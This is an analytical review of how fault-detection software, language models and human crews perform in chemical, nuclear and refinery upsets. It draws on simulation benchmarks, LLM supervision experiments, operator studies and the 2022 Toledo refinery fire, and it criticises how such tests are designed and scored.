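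Hartung and colleagues give several reasons for the drop. The plant's sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones, its faults developed gradually instead of in sudden steps, and its controllers partly hid the faults. They also cite a finding that an untrained neural network can score above 0.93 on the Tennessee Eastman data, so a high score on that data is weak evidence that a method works.

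The way F1 is calculated may explain part of the gap. On the ordinary version of F1, a program that always sounds the alarm scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of the data that is faulty. In the standard Tennessee Eastman test runs, the fault is present for 40 of the 48 hours, so this program would score 0.91. On the three real data sets, it would average about 0.50. Hartung and colleagues use a version of F1 adapted to time series, so these figures are not exactly comparable with their scores. But they suggest that the simulation inflated the methods' scores and that 0.532 is an even weaker result than it appears.

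### Why plant records are poor where they matter

Records from real plants would avoid the simulator's limits, but companies usually keep them private, so there are few to learn from. According to Werner and colleagues, the only openly available data on chemical processes until recently came from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first collection of real data for detecting anomalies in chemical processes, including some from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

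Even a company with full access to its own records has few examples of serious upsets, because engineers design plants to avoid them. Suppose an upset occurs once every 20 years in each unit, and a classifier needs 50 examples. A company with ten identical units would need 100 years to collect them. It can't cause upsets on purpose to get more examples. Werner and colleagues add that operators often document the few real ones incompletely.

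During that wait, the plant changes. Engineers replace equipment, catalysts age, and managers switch products, so a ten-year-old example may no longer match the plant. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) compares one detector for all products with separate detectors for each, on an extended Tennessee Eastman simulation. Knowing the product helped, but neither result was good, with an F1 score of 0.46 for the single detector and an average of 0.53 for the separate ones.

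Severe upsets also damage the data record. A fire or steam leak can disable nearby instruments, and a reading may freeze or disappear just as the upset becomes serious. Anyone preparing the data may then delete that stretch as unusable. Researchers also commonly leave out startups and shutdowns, as Hartung and Werner both did. This simplifies the analysis but removes the periods when, according to the CSB, process safety incidents are most frequent.

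The record also reflects operators' own actions. If an experienced operator cuts the feed within ten minutes whenever a certain fault raises the pressure, most examples of that fault will show a low feed rate and falling pressure. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the operator's response instead of the fault. It would look accurate on past data but be least reliable in the first ten minutes, before anyone had acted. It could also get worse if operators began to wait for its advice. The upsets that operators caught earliest may not appear in the record, because nothing went wrong enough for anyone to label them.

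### A fair test on unforeseen upsets

A fair test would leave whole fault mechanisms out of the training data, as Aseeri did, and not just unusual severities of a familiar fault. It should include combinations of faults, and failures of the instruments that the diagnosis depends on. The developers should set every threshold beforehand, without knowing which faults the test contains. Otherwise they can tune the software to those faults, as Kim and colleagues in effect did.

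A test of diagnostic software should not give it a list of possible answers, because operators have no such list in an unforeseen upset. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), which tests language models on the Tennessee Eastman plant, supplies all six candidates: five faults and normal operation. Without a list, the software would answer in its own words, and experts would have to judge whether it identified the right part of the plant and the right mechanism. An answer of "unknown" should score higher than a confident wrong answer and lower than a correct one. A diagnosis should count only if it comes early enough for operators to act before the plant trips.

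Testers should also report every fault they tried. Ammar Khodja and colleagues note in their graph-network study that most Tennessee Eastman papers leave out three faults widely regarded as undetectable. They kept all twenty faults, and their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.772. The same group's comparison of detection methods gives no results for those three faults.

The next test should use a plant other than the one that supplied the training data. *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* takes a step in that direction by training a diagnostic program on one simulator and testing it on a simulator of a different type of nuclear plant. That design would expose software that had learned only patterns specific to one simulator. Testing for unforeseen upsets as well would require the second simulator to include accidents that the first did not.

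Testing a program on unseen faults requires many of them. If a program diagnosed 20 unseen faults without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would need 59 correct diagnoses in a row to bring that limit below 5 per cent, and that is nearly three times as many faults as the standard Tennessee Eastman set contains. The calculation also assumes that the test faults are a random sample of those the plant will eventually have, but nobody can sample faults that are still unforeseen.

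## How reasoning models perform in plant upsets

A reasoning model needs no recorded examples of a fault, so poor plant records hinder it less than they hinder a classifier. The strongest evidence that it can manage an upset comes from Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC. In July 2026, Alhazmi let language models manage upsets on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The models had no training or worked examples for the task, and they acted without an operator's approval.

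### What the model reads and what it can do

Alhazmi ran the plant on its basic feedback loops and added a language model as a supervisory layer above them. Software called the model when a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run.

A program converted the raw readings into a summary of what an operator would want to know, and the model worked from that summary. It listed the active alarms, how fast important measurements were changing, how soon each would reach its trip limit, and which valves could not open or close any further. It also included material balances that did not add up, instruments with conflicting readings, and a forecast of what would happen if nobody intervened. The model had fixed instructions to put safety before production and to leave disturbances alone if they would correct themselves.

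The model then had to choose one of twelve diagnoses. Eight were specific faults, such as a change in feed composition, a loss of feed, poor condenser cooling or a faulty sensor. The other four were a compound fault, a change of operating point, "unknown" and "none".

The model proposed one action along with its diagnosis. It could change one of nine setpoints by a limited amount, start one of four written procedures (two of them production cuts of 25 and 50 per cent), do nothing, or shut the plant down. Alhazmi had turned off two sets of extra control loops, which correct the balance of reactants and cut production near a limit, and the model could also switch these on. It could not move a valve directly.

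Before proposing an action, the model could try it on a simulator. A separate program then checked the proposal against fixed limits. For setpoint changes and extra loops, the program also simulated the next six hours and rejected any action predicted to trip a plant that would otherwise keep running. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. Both simulations left out the actual disturbance because an operator would not know it, so they could wrongly predict that an action was safe.

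In the run where the ratio of A to C shifted, Claude Sonnet 5, the experiment's main model, responded to the pressure alarm by trying the reactant-balancing loops on the simulator. It diagnosed a change in feed composition and switched the loops on. It later cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours instead of tripping.

### Results in 39 episodes

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes per model. The basic loops could handle five of the scenarios without help. In the five dangerous scenarios, the basic loops always failed to prevent a plant trip. The remaining three required a change of product grade that the basic loops could not deliver.

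| What supervised the plant | Episodes within safety limits (of 39) | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 24 | none |
| Basic loops plus both sets of extra loops | 39 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

All the models did much better than the basic loops, and the cheapest did as well as the most expensive. None did better than the extra loops, which engineers had designed for this plant decades earlier. In the dangerous episodes, Sonnet 5 at high effort was more cautious than the extra loops. It kept peak pressure slightly lower but ran the reactant feed about 19 per cent below theirs, and a count of trips does not include that lost production.

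Sonnet 5 at high effort named the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, but Alhazmi counted an episode as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. The final diagnoses were less accurate. Four of the five dangerous scenarios also involved the same imbalance of reactants, so a program that always gave that answer would probably have been right in 12 of the 15 episodes.

Alhazmi also wrote a fixed table of rules based on ordinary alarm response, such as cutting production when pressure became critical and switching on the extra loops when alarms persisted. With the same summary and permitted actions, the table also kept the plant within its limits, but it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes. Alhazmi concludes that reasoning adds diagnosis. That is probably right, but the table reacted to alarm thresholds without trying to diagnose the cause, and a trained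 classifier would have been a stronger comparison. The result also means that nobody had to know the cause to keep the plant running through these upsets, although knowing it would matter later for repairing the feed.

The separate checks contributed little to the main model's success. Alhazmi reran Sonnet 5 at high effort without the simulation check, then with no checks at all, and the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times. In the original runs, the simulation check had never rejected a proposal, and the fixed limits had rejected three. Even without the checks, the model still had the same short menu of actions, most of them fairly safe, and could still consult the simulator. Alhazmi did not repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which had 27 proposals rejected.

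### Three trips and 42 needless interventions

The four model configurations supervised 156 episodes between them, and three ended in a trip.

In one run, Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed a change in feed composition at high production as a sticking valve. It switched on the loops that cut production and kept adjusting setpoints, but the stripper overfilled and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort, in the same scenario with the same noise, the model found the right cause. It switched on the reactant-balancing loops and cut production in stages to keep the vessels from overfilling. This is a single pair of runs, so the difference could be luck, but it shows how a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong remedy.

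GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips. In one, the feed composition was varying at random and the basic loops were handling it. The model diagnosed a compound fault while the reactor pressure was still normal, and its interventions drained the stripper. In the other, it correctly diagnosed a change in composition and switched on the right loops, but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not occurred. The setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper.

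The checks prevented none of these trips because each check covered only one action, and each action looked acceptable by itself. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole course of an intervention instead.

The models acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, and the plant stayed within its limits in 41 of those 42. Even one harmful case in 60 could matter in a real plant, where harmless disturbances are presumably far more frequent than dangerous ones. If there were 100 harmless disturbances for every upset that would otherwise trip the plant, a model that turned one in 60 of those disturbances into a trip would cause more trips than it prevented. The one-in-60 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single run by GLM-5.2, but a company would want an accurate figure before letting a model act on every alarm.

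### Why this was not a test of unforeseen upsets

Nobody had trained the models on examples of Alhazmi's dangerous scenarios, but engineers had foreseen all of them well enough to build the loops that correct them. Those loops were among the options the models could choose from, so a table of rules could also succeed. Alhazmi acknowledges that upsets with no prepared remedy would be a harder test. The models' training data also probably included material about this plant and how to control it.

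None of the scenarios included a faulty instrument, so "sensor fault" was never the right answer. Real upsets often involve misleading readings, as Three Mile Island did. A false reading would also have corrupted the summary the model relied on.

The grade changes showed how much depends on that summary. It originally listed the target and measured product grades side by side, but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 took no action in any of the three runs and left the product 13.6 percentage points from its target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 points. This fix required someone to recognize that the difference mattered, and in an unforeseen upset the important quantity may be one that nobody thought to calculate.

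Also, every dangerous upset in the scenarios was recoverable, and Alhazmi counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, so always continuing instead of shutting down never hurt a model's results.

The three runs of each scenario differed only in measurement noise, so it is safer to count the 15 dangerous episodes as five tests. If those five were a random sample of upsets, five successes would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The plant was also a simulation, and Alhazmi made no comparison with human operators, who might also have saved the plant every time if given the same summary and menu.

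Together, the results are good evidence that a reasoning model can choose among prepared remedies in a foreseen upset. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an unforeseen upset, where there may be no suitable remedy to choose.

### Diagnosis from sensor data

Other researchers have tested diagnosis separately, with less favourable results. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* describes a test of seven current models on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman plant. Each model received a numerical summary of the measurements and had to choose among normal operation and five faults. The models averaged 65 per cent correct, against 17 for guessing, while a simple classifier trained on examples of the same conditions scored 83 per cent. The researcher deliberately chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to be worth second-guessing, so a better one would presumably have widened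 the gap.

One of the seven was Sonnet 5, Alhazmi's main model. The models had one attempt at each case, at low reasoning effort. The summary they were given did not include the forecasts or times to a limit that Alhazmi's did. Raising the reasoning effort improved four models' accuracy by about five points. Much of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from the help the models received.

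The test also measured how models performed when told the classifier's answer. Their average accuracy rose to 77 per cent, still below that of the classifier alone. In 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the model had initially been wrong, the model's final answer was still wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, but also abandoned three-quarters of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Telling the models to weigh the two diagnoses against the evidence did not help. Products that put a language model on top of existing diagnostic software can therefore perform worse than the software alone.

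In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi (2025) tested whether two older language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, could directly read sensor data from a simulated building air-conditioning system. The models' best F1 score for detecting faults was 0.84, against 0.85 for simple statistical rules. Neither score means much, because about 73 per cent of the test periods contained a fault, and a program that always sounded the alarm would have scored 0.84.

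The models were also poor at naming the fault, even though their instructions described the typical signs of all three faults. When Lee and colleagues used a separate prompt for each type, GPT-4o found about 94 per cent of the faults, but more than half of its positive answers were wrong. Showing the models their past mistakes generally made them worse, and most kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period. One model treated a high airflow as a fault when an expert would have expected it in hot weather. These were not reasoning models and are now well behind the best, so the study is weak evidence about what current models can do. It does show that a model can give a plausible written explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

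### Recovery when the fault is known

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) told language models which fault had occurred and tested how well they planned a response. A simulator checked each recovery the models proposed. On a small simulated mixing plant with tanks, valves and two pumps, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. On a simulated reactor, where the models had to choose new setpoints for temperature, level and feed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

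When a sensor on the mixing plant was faulty, GPT-4o-mini sometimes switched to the bypass pump although the normal route still worked. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, the model found an acceptable response in only four of ten runs. Its proposals kept failing the simulation even after it received feedback on why they had failed. Feedback from a checker can correct a slip, but it may not help when a model's interpretation of the problem is wrong.

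A typical recovery took between half a minute and a minute, which is fast enough for most process upsets. The method has a more basic limit in unforeseen upsets because, as Vyas and colleagues point out, the simulator can test an action only against faults that someone has already modelled. Their tutorial on the same design describes a simpler check that only compares a proposal with the plant's rules and equipment list. This check doesn't need a model of the fault, but it would approve a temperature target that the damaged cooling system could not reach.

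Vyas and Mercangöz gave four small language models harder problems on their simulated acetone plant, where two or three faults could occur together and the models did not have the answer in advance. With checks in place, three of the models reduced plant stops from 18 in 20 scenarios to between five and eight, and avoided roughly half to two-thirds of the financial loss. No single action could have prevented four of the stops, so five was close to the minimum.

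Checks mattered more here than in Alhazmi's experiment. With the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times without checks, 7 times when fixed rules screened the model's proposals, and 15 times when another language model screened them. A strong model choosing from a short list of options may not need a checker, but a company that wants to run a small model on its own computers probably does.

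These are the most encouraging results so far for combinations of faults. However, the models had a database that linked equipment to possible interventions, and the simulated plant did not change while they worked out a response. The simulator used for checking also matched the plant exactly, which no real simulator does.

### Deciding when to stop

An experiment with underwater vehicles gives some idea of how models behave when continuing is the wrong choice. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) simulated an uncrewed submarine whose nose was pushed down by a weight that had shifted forward, a fault for which the vehicle's software had no prepared response. A language model received the symptoms, recent readings and some general engineering notes, but no list of possible faults. It had to suggest causes in order of likelihood and decide whether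 to continue the mission or drop ballast and surface.

GPT-5.5 included the true cause among its first three suggestions in 85 to 90 per cent of trials. It put that cause first in 70 to 75 per cent of trials when the prompt gave fuller engineering guidance, and in 43 per cent when the guidance was minimal. The model did fairly well, and suggesting causes is closer to diagnosing an unforeseen upset than choosing from Alhazmi's twelve options is.

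GPT-5.5's decisions were less reliable. After a large weight shift, the vehicle could no longer control its depth and had to surface. GPT-5.5 made the right choice every time if the weight moved while the vehicle was cruising level. If the weight moved during a dive, when a nose-down attitude looked normal, it chose to surface in only 33 per cent of trials. Gemma 4, a much smaller model, seldom identified the cause but always chose to surface, which was correct after large shifts and wrong after small ones.

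Halba and colleagues conclude that researchers should score diagnosis and decisions separately. The same problem could arise in a process plant, although a plant differs from a submarine. A model that correctly suspects a blocked condenser might keep trying to save production when it should shut down. In that case, the trip would normally force a shutdown.

### The reactor operators' examination

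*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested a language model on the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a multiple-choice test of reactor physics, thermodynamics and plant components that was part of the US licensing process until 2022. Human candidates needed 80 per cent to pass. The researchers marked each of 14 past exams separately, as the regulator did.

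The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on one workstation, because nuclear companies often cannot send plant information to an outside service. At first it scored 52 per cent and passed none of the test papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the regulator's question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in government handbooks. After these changes, it passed eight papers and scored just under 80 per cent overall. The researchers had removed training questions that appeared word for word in the test papers, but some reworded versions probably remained, which would have made the test easier.

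The examination measures textbook knowledge and does not cover emergency procedures. Human candidates must also pass a written examination on a particular plant and an operating test. Passing would show that a model can answer questions about why water boils when pressure falls, but not that it would recognise this boiling when the level reading is misleading. The result also provides little evidence about larger models, which might well pass without special training.

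### An experiment that would settle the question

The most useful next experiment would give reasoning models and licensed crews the same unforeseen upsets. Part of it would be cheap, because Alhazmi has published the test software and a full set of 39 episodes with the most expensive model cost about $90. Someone could remove the extra control loops and written procedures from the menu, leaving only the setpoints. Engineers with plenty of time would first have to find out which upsets a series of setpoint changes can correct. The test should also include some upsets that nothing can correct, so that shutting down is sometimes the right answer.

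False readings are equally important. One of the faults in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation makes the reactor pressure read 1.2 bar too low. The control loop responds by closing the vent, and the true pressure rises. When it reaches 4.0 bar, where automatic protection first acts, the screen shows 2.8 bar, slightly below the normal 3.0. An operator or model relying on the gauge will look for a cause of low pressure. Either one can find the real problem only by noticing that the vent is closed and that the other readings do not match the pressure reading.

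A fair test of a reasoning model has the same requirements as a fair test of diagnostic software, including an unfamiliar plant and no list of possible answers. The team that designs the faults should also be independent of the team that prepares the model's summary and menu. Otherwise, the summary may happen to include just what the model needs. Experts should mark the first diagnosis without knowing whether it came from a crew or a model.

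Crews and models would need the same readings and the same time, with the simulated plant running while they think. Both should be able to ask a field operator to check a valve. The experiment should test crews alone, models alone, and crews advised by a model. It should also test a fixed table of rules, because Alhazmi's table did as well as the models at keeping the plant safe. The researchers should report trips, lost production and needless interventions, since a system could reduce one of these by increasing another.

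Such a study would have to be larger than most studies of operators. If crews saved 70 per cent of upsets and models saved 90 per cent, researchers would need about 62 runs by each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because runs by the same crew resemble one another. The Halden display study had 36 crew runs in total.

If the models did as well as the crews on upsets with no prepared remedy, including those with false readings, that would be direct evidence for automating the response to unforeseen upsets. If they matched the crews only when a suitable remedy had already been prepared, companies would probably gain more from preparing more remedies, and a table of rules might be enough to choose among them.

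## How well operators cope when the procedures run out

Roth and colleagues have already done part of that experiment. They ran crews from two nuclear plants through simulated emergencies that the crews' written procedures did not fully cover. The emergencies were a leak from the reactor circuit into a low-pressure system and a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor, and each plant ran its own variant of both. Up to 11 crews per plant took part, some on regular shift and others made up of licensed office staff, and the researchers analysed 38 cases from video recordings. The crews knew that something was about to go wrong, which must have made it easier to notice than on a quiet night shift.

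### A leak whose procedure most crews could not reach

In the leak scenarios, water from the reactor circuit leaked past two closed valves into the residual heat removal system, low-pressure pipework that cools the reactor after a shutdown. A relief valve passed some of this water to a collection tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. This looked to the operators like an ordinary leak inside containment, but the greater danger was that the low-pressure pipework would break outside the building.

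The second plant had a procedure for this accident. Crews could reach it only from one step of the general loss-of-coolant procedure, and only if instruments then showed radiation in the neighbouring auxiliary building. Roth and colleagues timed the fault so that the radiation would normally appear after crews had passed that step. Of the nine crews they analysed, six came to the step too early and two took a permitted route that missed it, and the rules gave these eight crews no reason to go back.

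Most crews soon doubted the obvious explanation. Five noticed that pressure and humidity in containment were too low for the rate at which the reactor was losing water, and three others became suspicious because of the burst tank. The researchers had suppressed the alarm that would have pointed to the heat removal system, so the direct evidence was on gauges that no procedure told anyone to check. Seven crews found the source early by working through the pipes that could feed the tank. One crew explained afterwards that the other possible sources were monitored and looked normal, which left the heat removal system.

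Then a heat exchanger broke and radioactive water entered a separate cooling system. Seven crews eventually connected this with the first leak, and five identified the heat exchanger as the cause, although an instructor had told one of them. At least seven crews closed off the heat exchanger, so some took the right action without being sure of the cause.

One crew got stuck in a loop between two procedures. The first sent the crew to the second if pressure was rising, and the second had it switch off injection pumps. Pressure then fell, which sent the crew back to the first procedure, where it switched the pumps on again. Because the pumps almost exactly made up for the leak, this could have gone on indefinitely. The crew's technical advisor recognised the loop on the second pass and suggested leaving the pumps off, so that pressure would be falling at the decisive step and the crew could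 continue towards cooling the plant down. The supervisors studied both procedures and agreed. This solution was sound, but an expert on the procedures later suggested that it would have been better to restart the pumps and refuse to switch procedures again.

One supervisor moved to the cooldown procedure although the plant did not quite meet the written condition for it, and announced the move as a "judgment call". Another found a misworded step that would have sent the crew to the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube if there was no sign of a rupture.

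The weakest crew had the same training and instruments. One member saw that the tank had burst but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor knew that one half of the heat removal system was out of service and apparently assumed that it was also closed off. Nobody corrected the mistake, and the crew never isolated the heat exchanger, even though a procedure they had open included that step.

### Missed alarms and unused discretion

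At the first plant, the procedure required crews to identify and isolate the leak but gave no instructions for doing so. Less than a minute before the reactor tripped, an alarm from the heat removal system sounded among many other alarms, and six of the 11 crews missed it. Four of the five crews that noticed it identified the problem early, while four of the six that missed it identified the problem only after a call from the auxiliary building.

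Eight of the 11 crews ended with one explanation that fitted all the symptoms, while two believed there were two separate leaks. Three crews began with an implausible explanation and later replaced it with a better one. Each time, a different crew member proposed the better explanation. Three cases are not many, but they are a reason for caution about plans to have one person supervise more of a plant.

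In the first plant's other emergency, a relief valve leaked while its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The crews were deliberately cooling the plant, which also lowers pressure, so cooling could explain the early signs. Five of eight crews recognised the leak from later signs that cooling could not explain. One saw the level in the pressurizer rising while the pressure fell, reasoned that steam must be escaping from the top, and shut a backup valve before the collection tank burst. Another crew saw the same signs, attributed some of them to a failed seal, and never found the leak.

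Crews had more trouble with the next decision, which was whether to start safety injection (the emergency pumps) manually. Following their procedure, they had already blocked the automatic start, and a caution left the manual start to their judgment. Conditions got worse, but only one crew decided to start the pumps. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews said they thought they had to wait for an explicit criterion, such as a reactor vessel level below 40 per cent, by which time the risk of core damage would have been higher. The exercise ended well before that point, so nobody knows whether they would have waited.

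Starting the pumps and waiting both carried risks, but few crews weighed one against the other because most did not realise that the choice was theirs. They diagnosed the plant's condition reasonably well but failed at response planning, perhaps partly because they had been trained to follow procedures. Operators at the second plant did better with a different decision. After they restored the water supply, their procedure included steps that would have cut it off again, and most crews rightly skipped them.

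Roth and colleagues report that at least one crew in each scenario, or about 10 per cent, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Crews met the stricter standard of reaching the full explanation in only 17 of 28 cases (61 per cent) in the three scenarios described here, excluding the crew that learned it from an instructor. Neither figure shows how crews perform in general, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult.

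### Why complications defeat more crews

Nuclear companies usually get the crew failure rates for their risk calculations from human reliability analysis, in which specialists study a task and predict how often crews will fail at it. Two research programmes compared such predictions with the performance of real crews. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes the first, which used the Halden simulator. In its pilot phase, crews faced a simple and a complex version of a steam generator tube rupture, so the analysts had to predict the effect of the complications as well as the difficulty of the basic accident.

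The second programme used a training simulator at a US plant. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report how four crews of five operators did on four tasks:

| Scenario | Crews that failed the task |
|---|---|
| Tube rupture with no complications | 0 of 3 |
| Total loss of feedwater, then a tube rupture: first task | 0 of 4 |
| The same scenario: a later task | 3 of 4 |
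| Loss of a cooling-water system and of water to the main coolant pumps' seals | 4 of 4 |

Crews failed a task if they missed a set limit, often a time limit. Some limits were stricter than those in ordinary risk assessments, so a failure was not necessarily a disaster. The samples were also tiny. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, no failures among three crews is consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. The table is better evidence of which tasks were hard than of how often crews in general would fail at them.

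The recordings by Roth and colleagues help explain why complications matter so much. The first fault, or the crew's own actions, can mask a second fault, as happened with the leaking relief valve. The crew also has to investigate while continuing to work through the procedures. Roth and colleagues considered this one of the hardest parts of the leak scenarios, because time spent investigating the leak delayed the cooldown.

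The specialists ranked the tasks fairly well, but many of the nine teams underestimated the hardest one. Liao and colleagues think some teams had not worked out how the events would unfold and others drew wrong assumptions from interviews with plant staff. Analysts also tended to focus on the first diagnosis and leave out the thinking operators do while carrying out a response, which is where the crew caught between two procedures had trouble. A manager who is sure the plant's crews could handle a certain upset may be making similar mistakes.

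### The Toledo refinery, 19–20 September 2022

Nuclear crews had detailed procedures, even when they departed from them. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes how operators at Toledo had no instructions for several of the situations they faced.

On the evening of 19 September, a control room operator partly closed a valve to send more water to another unit. Water built up in the drum that collects naphtha from the top of a crude oil tower, and overnight it spilled into the naphtha. Pressure rose downstream, and at about 3:20 a.m. a relief valve opened. The night shift isolated the valve and got it to close.

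After 7 a.m. the pressure rose again. A second relief valve began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. One outside operator warned over the radio, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." At 7:48 the outside operators asked to bypass the equipment. The refinery coordinator, in the control room, did not agree until 7:55. By then a leak had started next to the bypass valve and nobody could reach it. At 8:12 a drain line broke off. The operators shut down that unit and sprayed water on the escaping naphtha, which probably prevented a fire.

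The crude tower kept running, but its naphtha now had only one place to go. The tower's pressure rose too high 11 times during the day shift. Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or circulating the oil already in it without adding more, but decided against both.

Soon after the night shift took over, an operator cut off the light crude, about a third of the tower's feed, to make less naphtha. Heavy crude automatically took its place. The sudden change upset the tower, and the naphtha drum went from 47 to 89 per cent full within five minutes. Needing somewhere to put the excess, the operator opened a valve to a gas plant that was out of service. The naphtha filled a tower there and overflowed through an open bypass into the drum that supplies fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces.

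At 6:16 p.m. the control room asked the outside operators to check the fuel gas drum, and then to drain it as fast as they could. An operator and a trainee, who were brothers, finally removed a cover from a valve and let the liquid out onto the ground. It ignited at 6:46, and both men died. At 7:04 someone in the control room realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve to the gas plant.

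### Skill, overload, information and management

Poor information contributed to almost every step. A few weeks earlier, the refinery had replaced the water gauge on the naphtha drum. The new gauge read 69 per cent instead of 100 when water spilled over, and nobody had told the operators. The night shift did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet of the tower in the gas plant, which made the tower overflow sooner. At the fuel gas drum, the outside operators thought they were draining the usual water-based solution. When they opened a small valve on one of the level instruments, its reading fell to zero, as if the drum were empty. A gas detector nearby registered a flammable concentration seven minutes before the fire, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room.

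The alarm flood made the available information harder to use. One alarm for high pressure in the crude tower stayed on for about eight hours, so it no longer gave operators new information. The fuel gas drum's level alarm came on at about 6:10, but the control room didn't ask anyone to check for six minutes. Naphtha took only about 11 minutes to get from the drum's inlet to the first furnace. The CSB thinks that operators might have traced the overflow and stopped it if they had been less overloaded.

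Management decided in the afternoon to keep the tower running but failed to pass on its advice. One participant summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it. The night coordinator told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance. The operator who sent naphtha to the gas plant also wanted to avoid tripping a compressor, which would have shut down another unit. These choices suggest a preference for staying in production but do not prove that anyone pressed the crew to put output before safety. Some of the refinery's procedures gave operators full authority to shut down an unsafe unit, but, as with the caution about safety injection, the written procedure was not enough. One operator considered the evening's events a "normal upset" and believed the crew could get it under control.

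Lack of skill also played a part. Replacing so much light crude with heavy crude at once was a poor way to steady an unstable tower, and the control room ordered the drum drained before asking what was filling it. Someone who understood the plant better might have connected the rising level in the drum with the valve opened half an hour earlier, but the refinery had not trained operators to trace the source of liquid in that drum. They could have stopped the flow by closing one valve if they had known its source, and an accurate account of which valves were open might have let them identify it.

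The CSB gives the immediate cause as the release of naphtha to the ground. It names five contributing failures: too few automatic safeguards against overflow, no timely shutdown, weak preparation for abnormal situations, the alarm flood, and lessons not learned from earlier incidents. The first is a strong argument for more automation. During the gas plant's design, a review team may have deleted an interlock that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower was too full. It would have worked whatever the reason for the high level. Closing the valve might still have forced the crude tower to shut down, but that would have been much better than what happened.

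### Upsets that leave no public record

The decision to open the valve to the gas plant will seem reckless to a reader who knows that the day ended in a fire. In November 2019, after the refinery lost steam pressure, an operator had opened the same valve for much the same reason. Naphtha reached the same fuel gas drum, but the crew closed the valve before any of it got to the furnaces. The 2019 decision was no better, but few people outside the refinery would have heard of it if the later fire had not led investigators to look for earlier warnings.

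It is difficult to judge operators from accident reports because the reports tend to leave out upsets that operators bring under control. The CSB investigates releases that kill or seriously injure people or cause substantial damage. If 20 September had ended without serious harm, its investigators would not have learned that the night shift got the relief valve closed at 3:20 a.m., or that the men kept 60,000 pounds of leaking naphtha from catching fire.

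The percentage of accidents that involve operator mistakes does not measure how often operators succeed, because it leaves out the upsets they controlled. Suppose operators at a group of plants meet 100 serious upsets and bring 95 under control. The other five become accidents, and investigators find operator mistakes in four of them, or 80 per cent. The percentage would be the same if 50 of the 100 upsets had become accidents and operators had made mistakes in 40 of those.

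Stories of brilliant improvised recoveries have the opposite bias, because people retell the ones that ended well. Operators may also get credit for upsets that would have passed by themselves. In Alhazmi's simulations, a crew that did nothing would have appeared to succeed 62 per cent of the time. Operators also sometimes cause the upset they then have to handle. At Toledo, actions in the control room caused both the partly closed water valve and the sudden change of crude.

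### Counting upsets before knowing how they end

To find operators' true success rate, a company would have to select upsets by how they begin. It could include every time a measurement came within a set distance of its trip limit or alarms exceeded a certain rate. Some plants already collect part of this data. According to a later CSB summary, the Toledo refinery has measured its alarm floods daily and monthly since the fire, and it reviews each case in which a console receives more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Such a log includes upsets that ended well, but it would miss problems that operators caught before many alarms sounded, which may be their best work. To find those, the company would also need to look for unusual manual adjustments during quiet periods.

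For each upset, reviewers would need to know whether a procedure covered it, what the operators could see, what they did and when, and who or what started it. They should judge the decisions before learning the outcome. Engineers could then replay the upset on a simulator without the operators' actions to estimate whether the plant would have recovered anyway. An orderly shutdown should count as a success if it was unsafe to keep running, and as a partial failure if a simple adjustment would have been enough.

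Results for foreseen and unforeseen upsets should be reported separately, because a combined average would depend mainly on how many easy cases the sample contained. If operators control about 70 per cent of unforeseen upsets, a random sample of roughly 80 would be enough to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. A unit that has one such upset every two years would take 160 years to produce that many, but 40 similar units could produce them in four years. Companies would have to share records they now keep private, including records of mistakes that did no harm.

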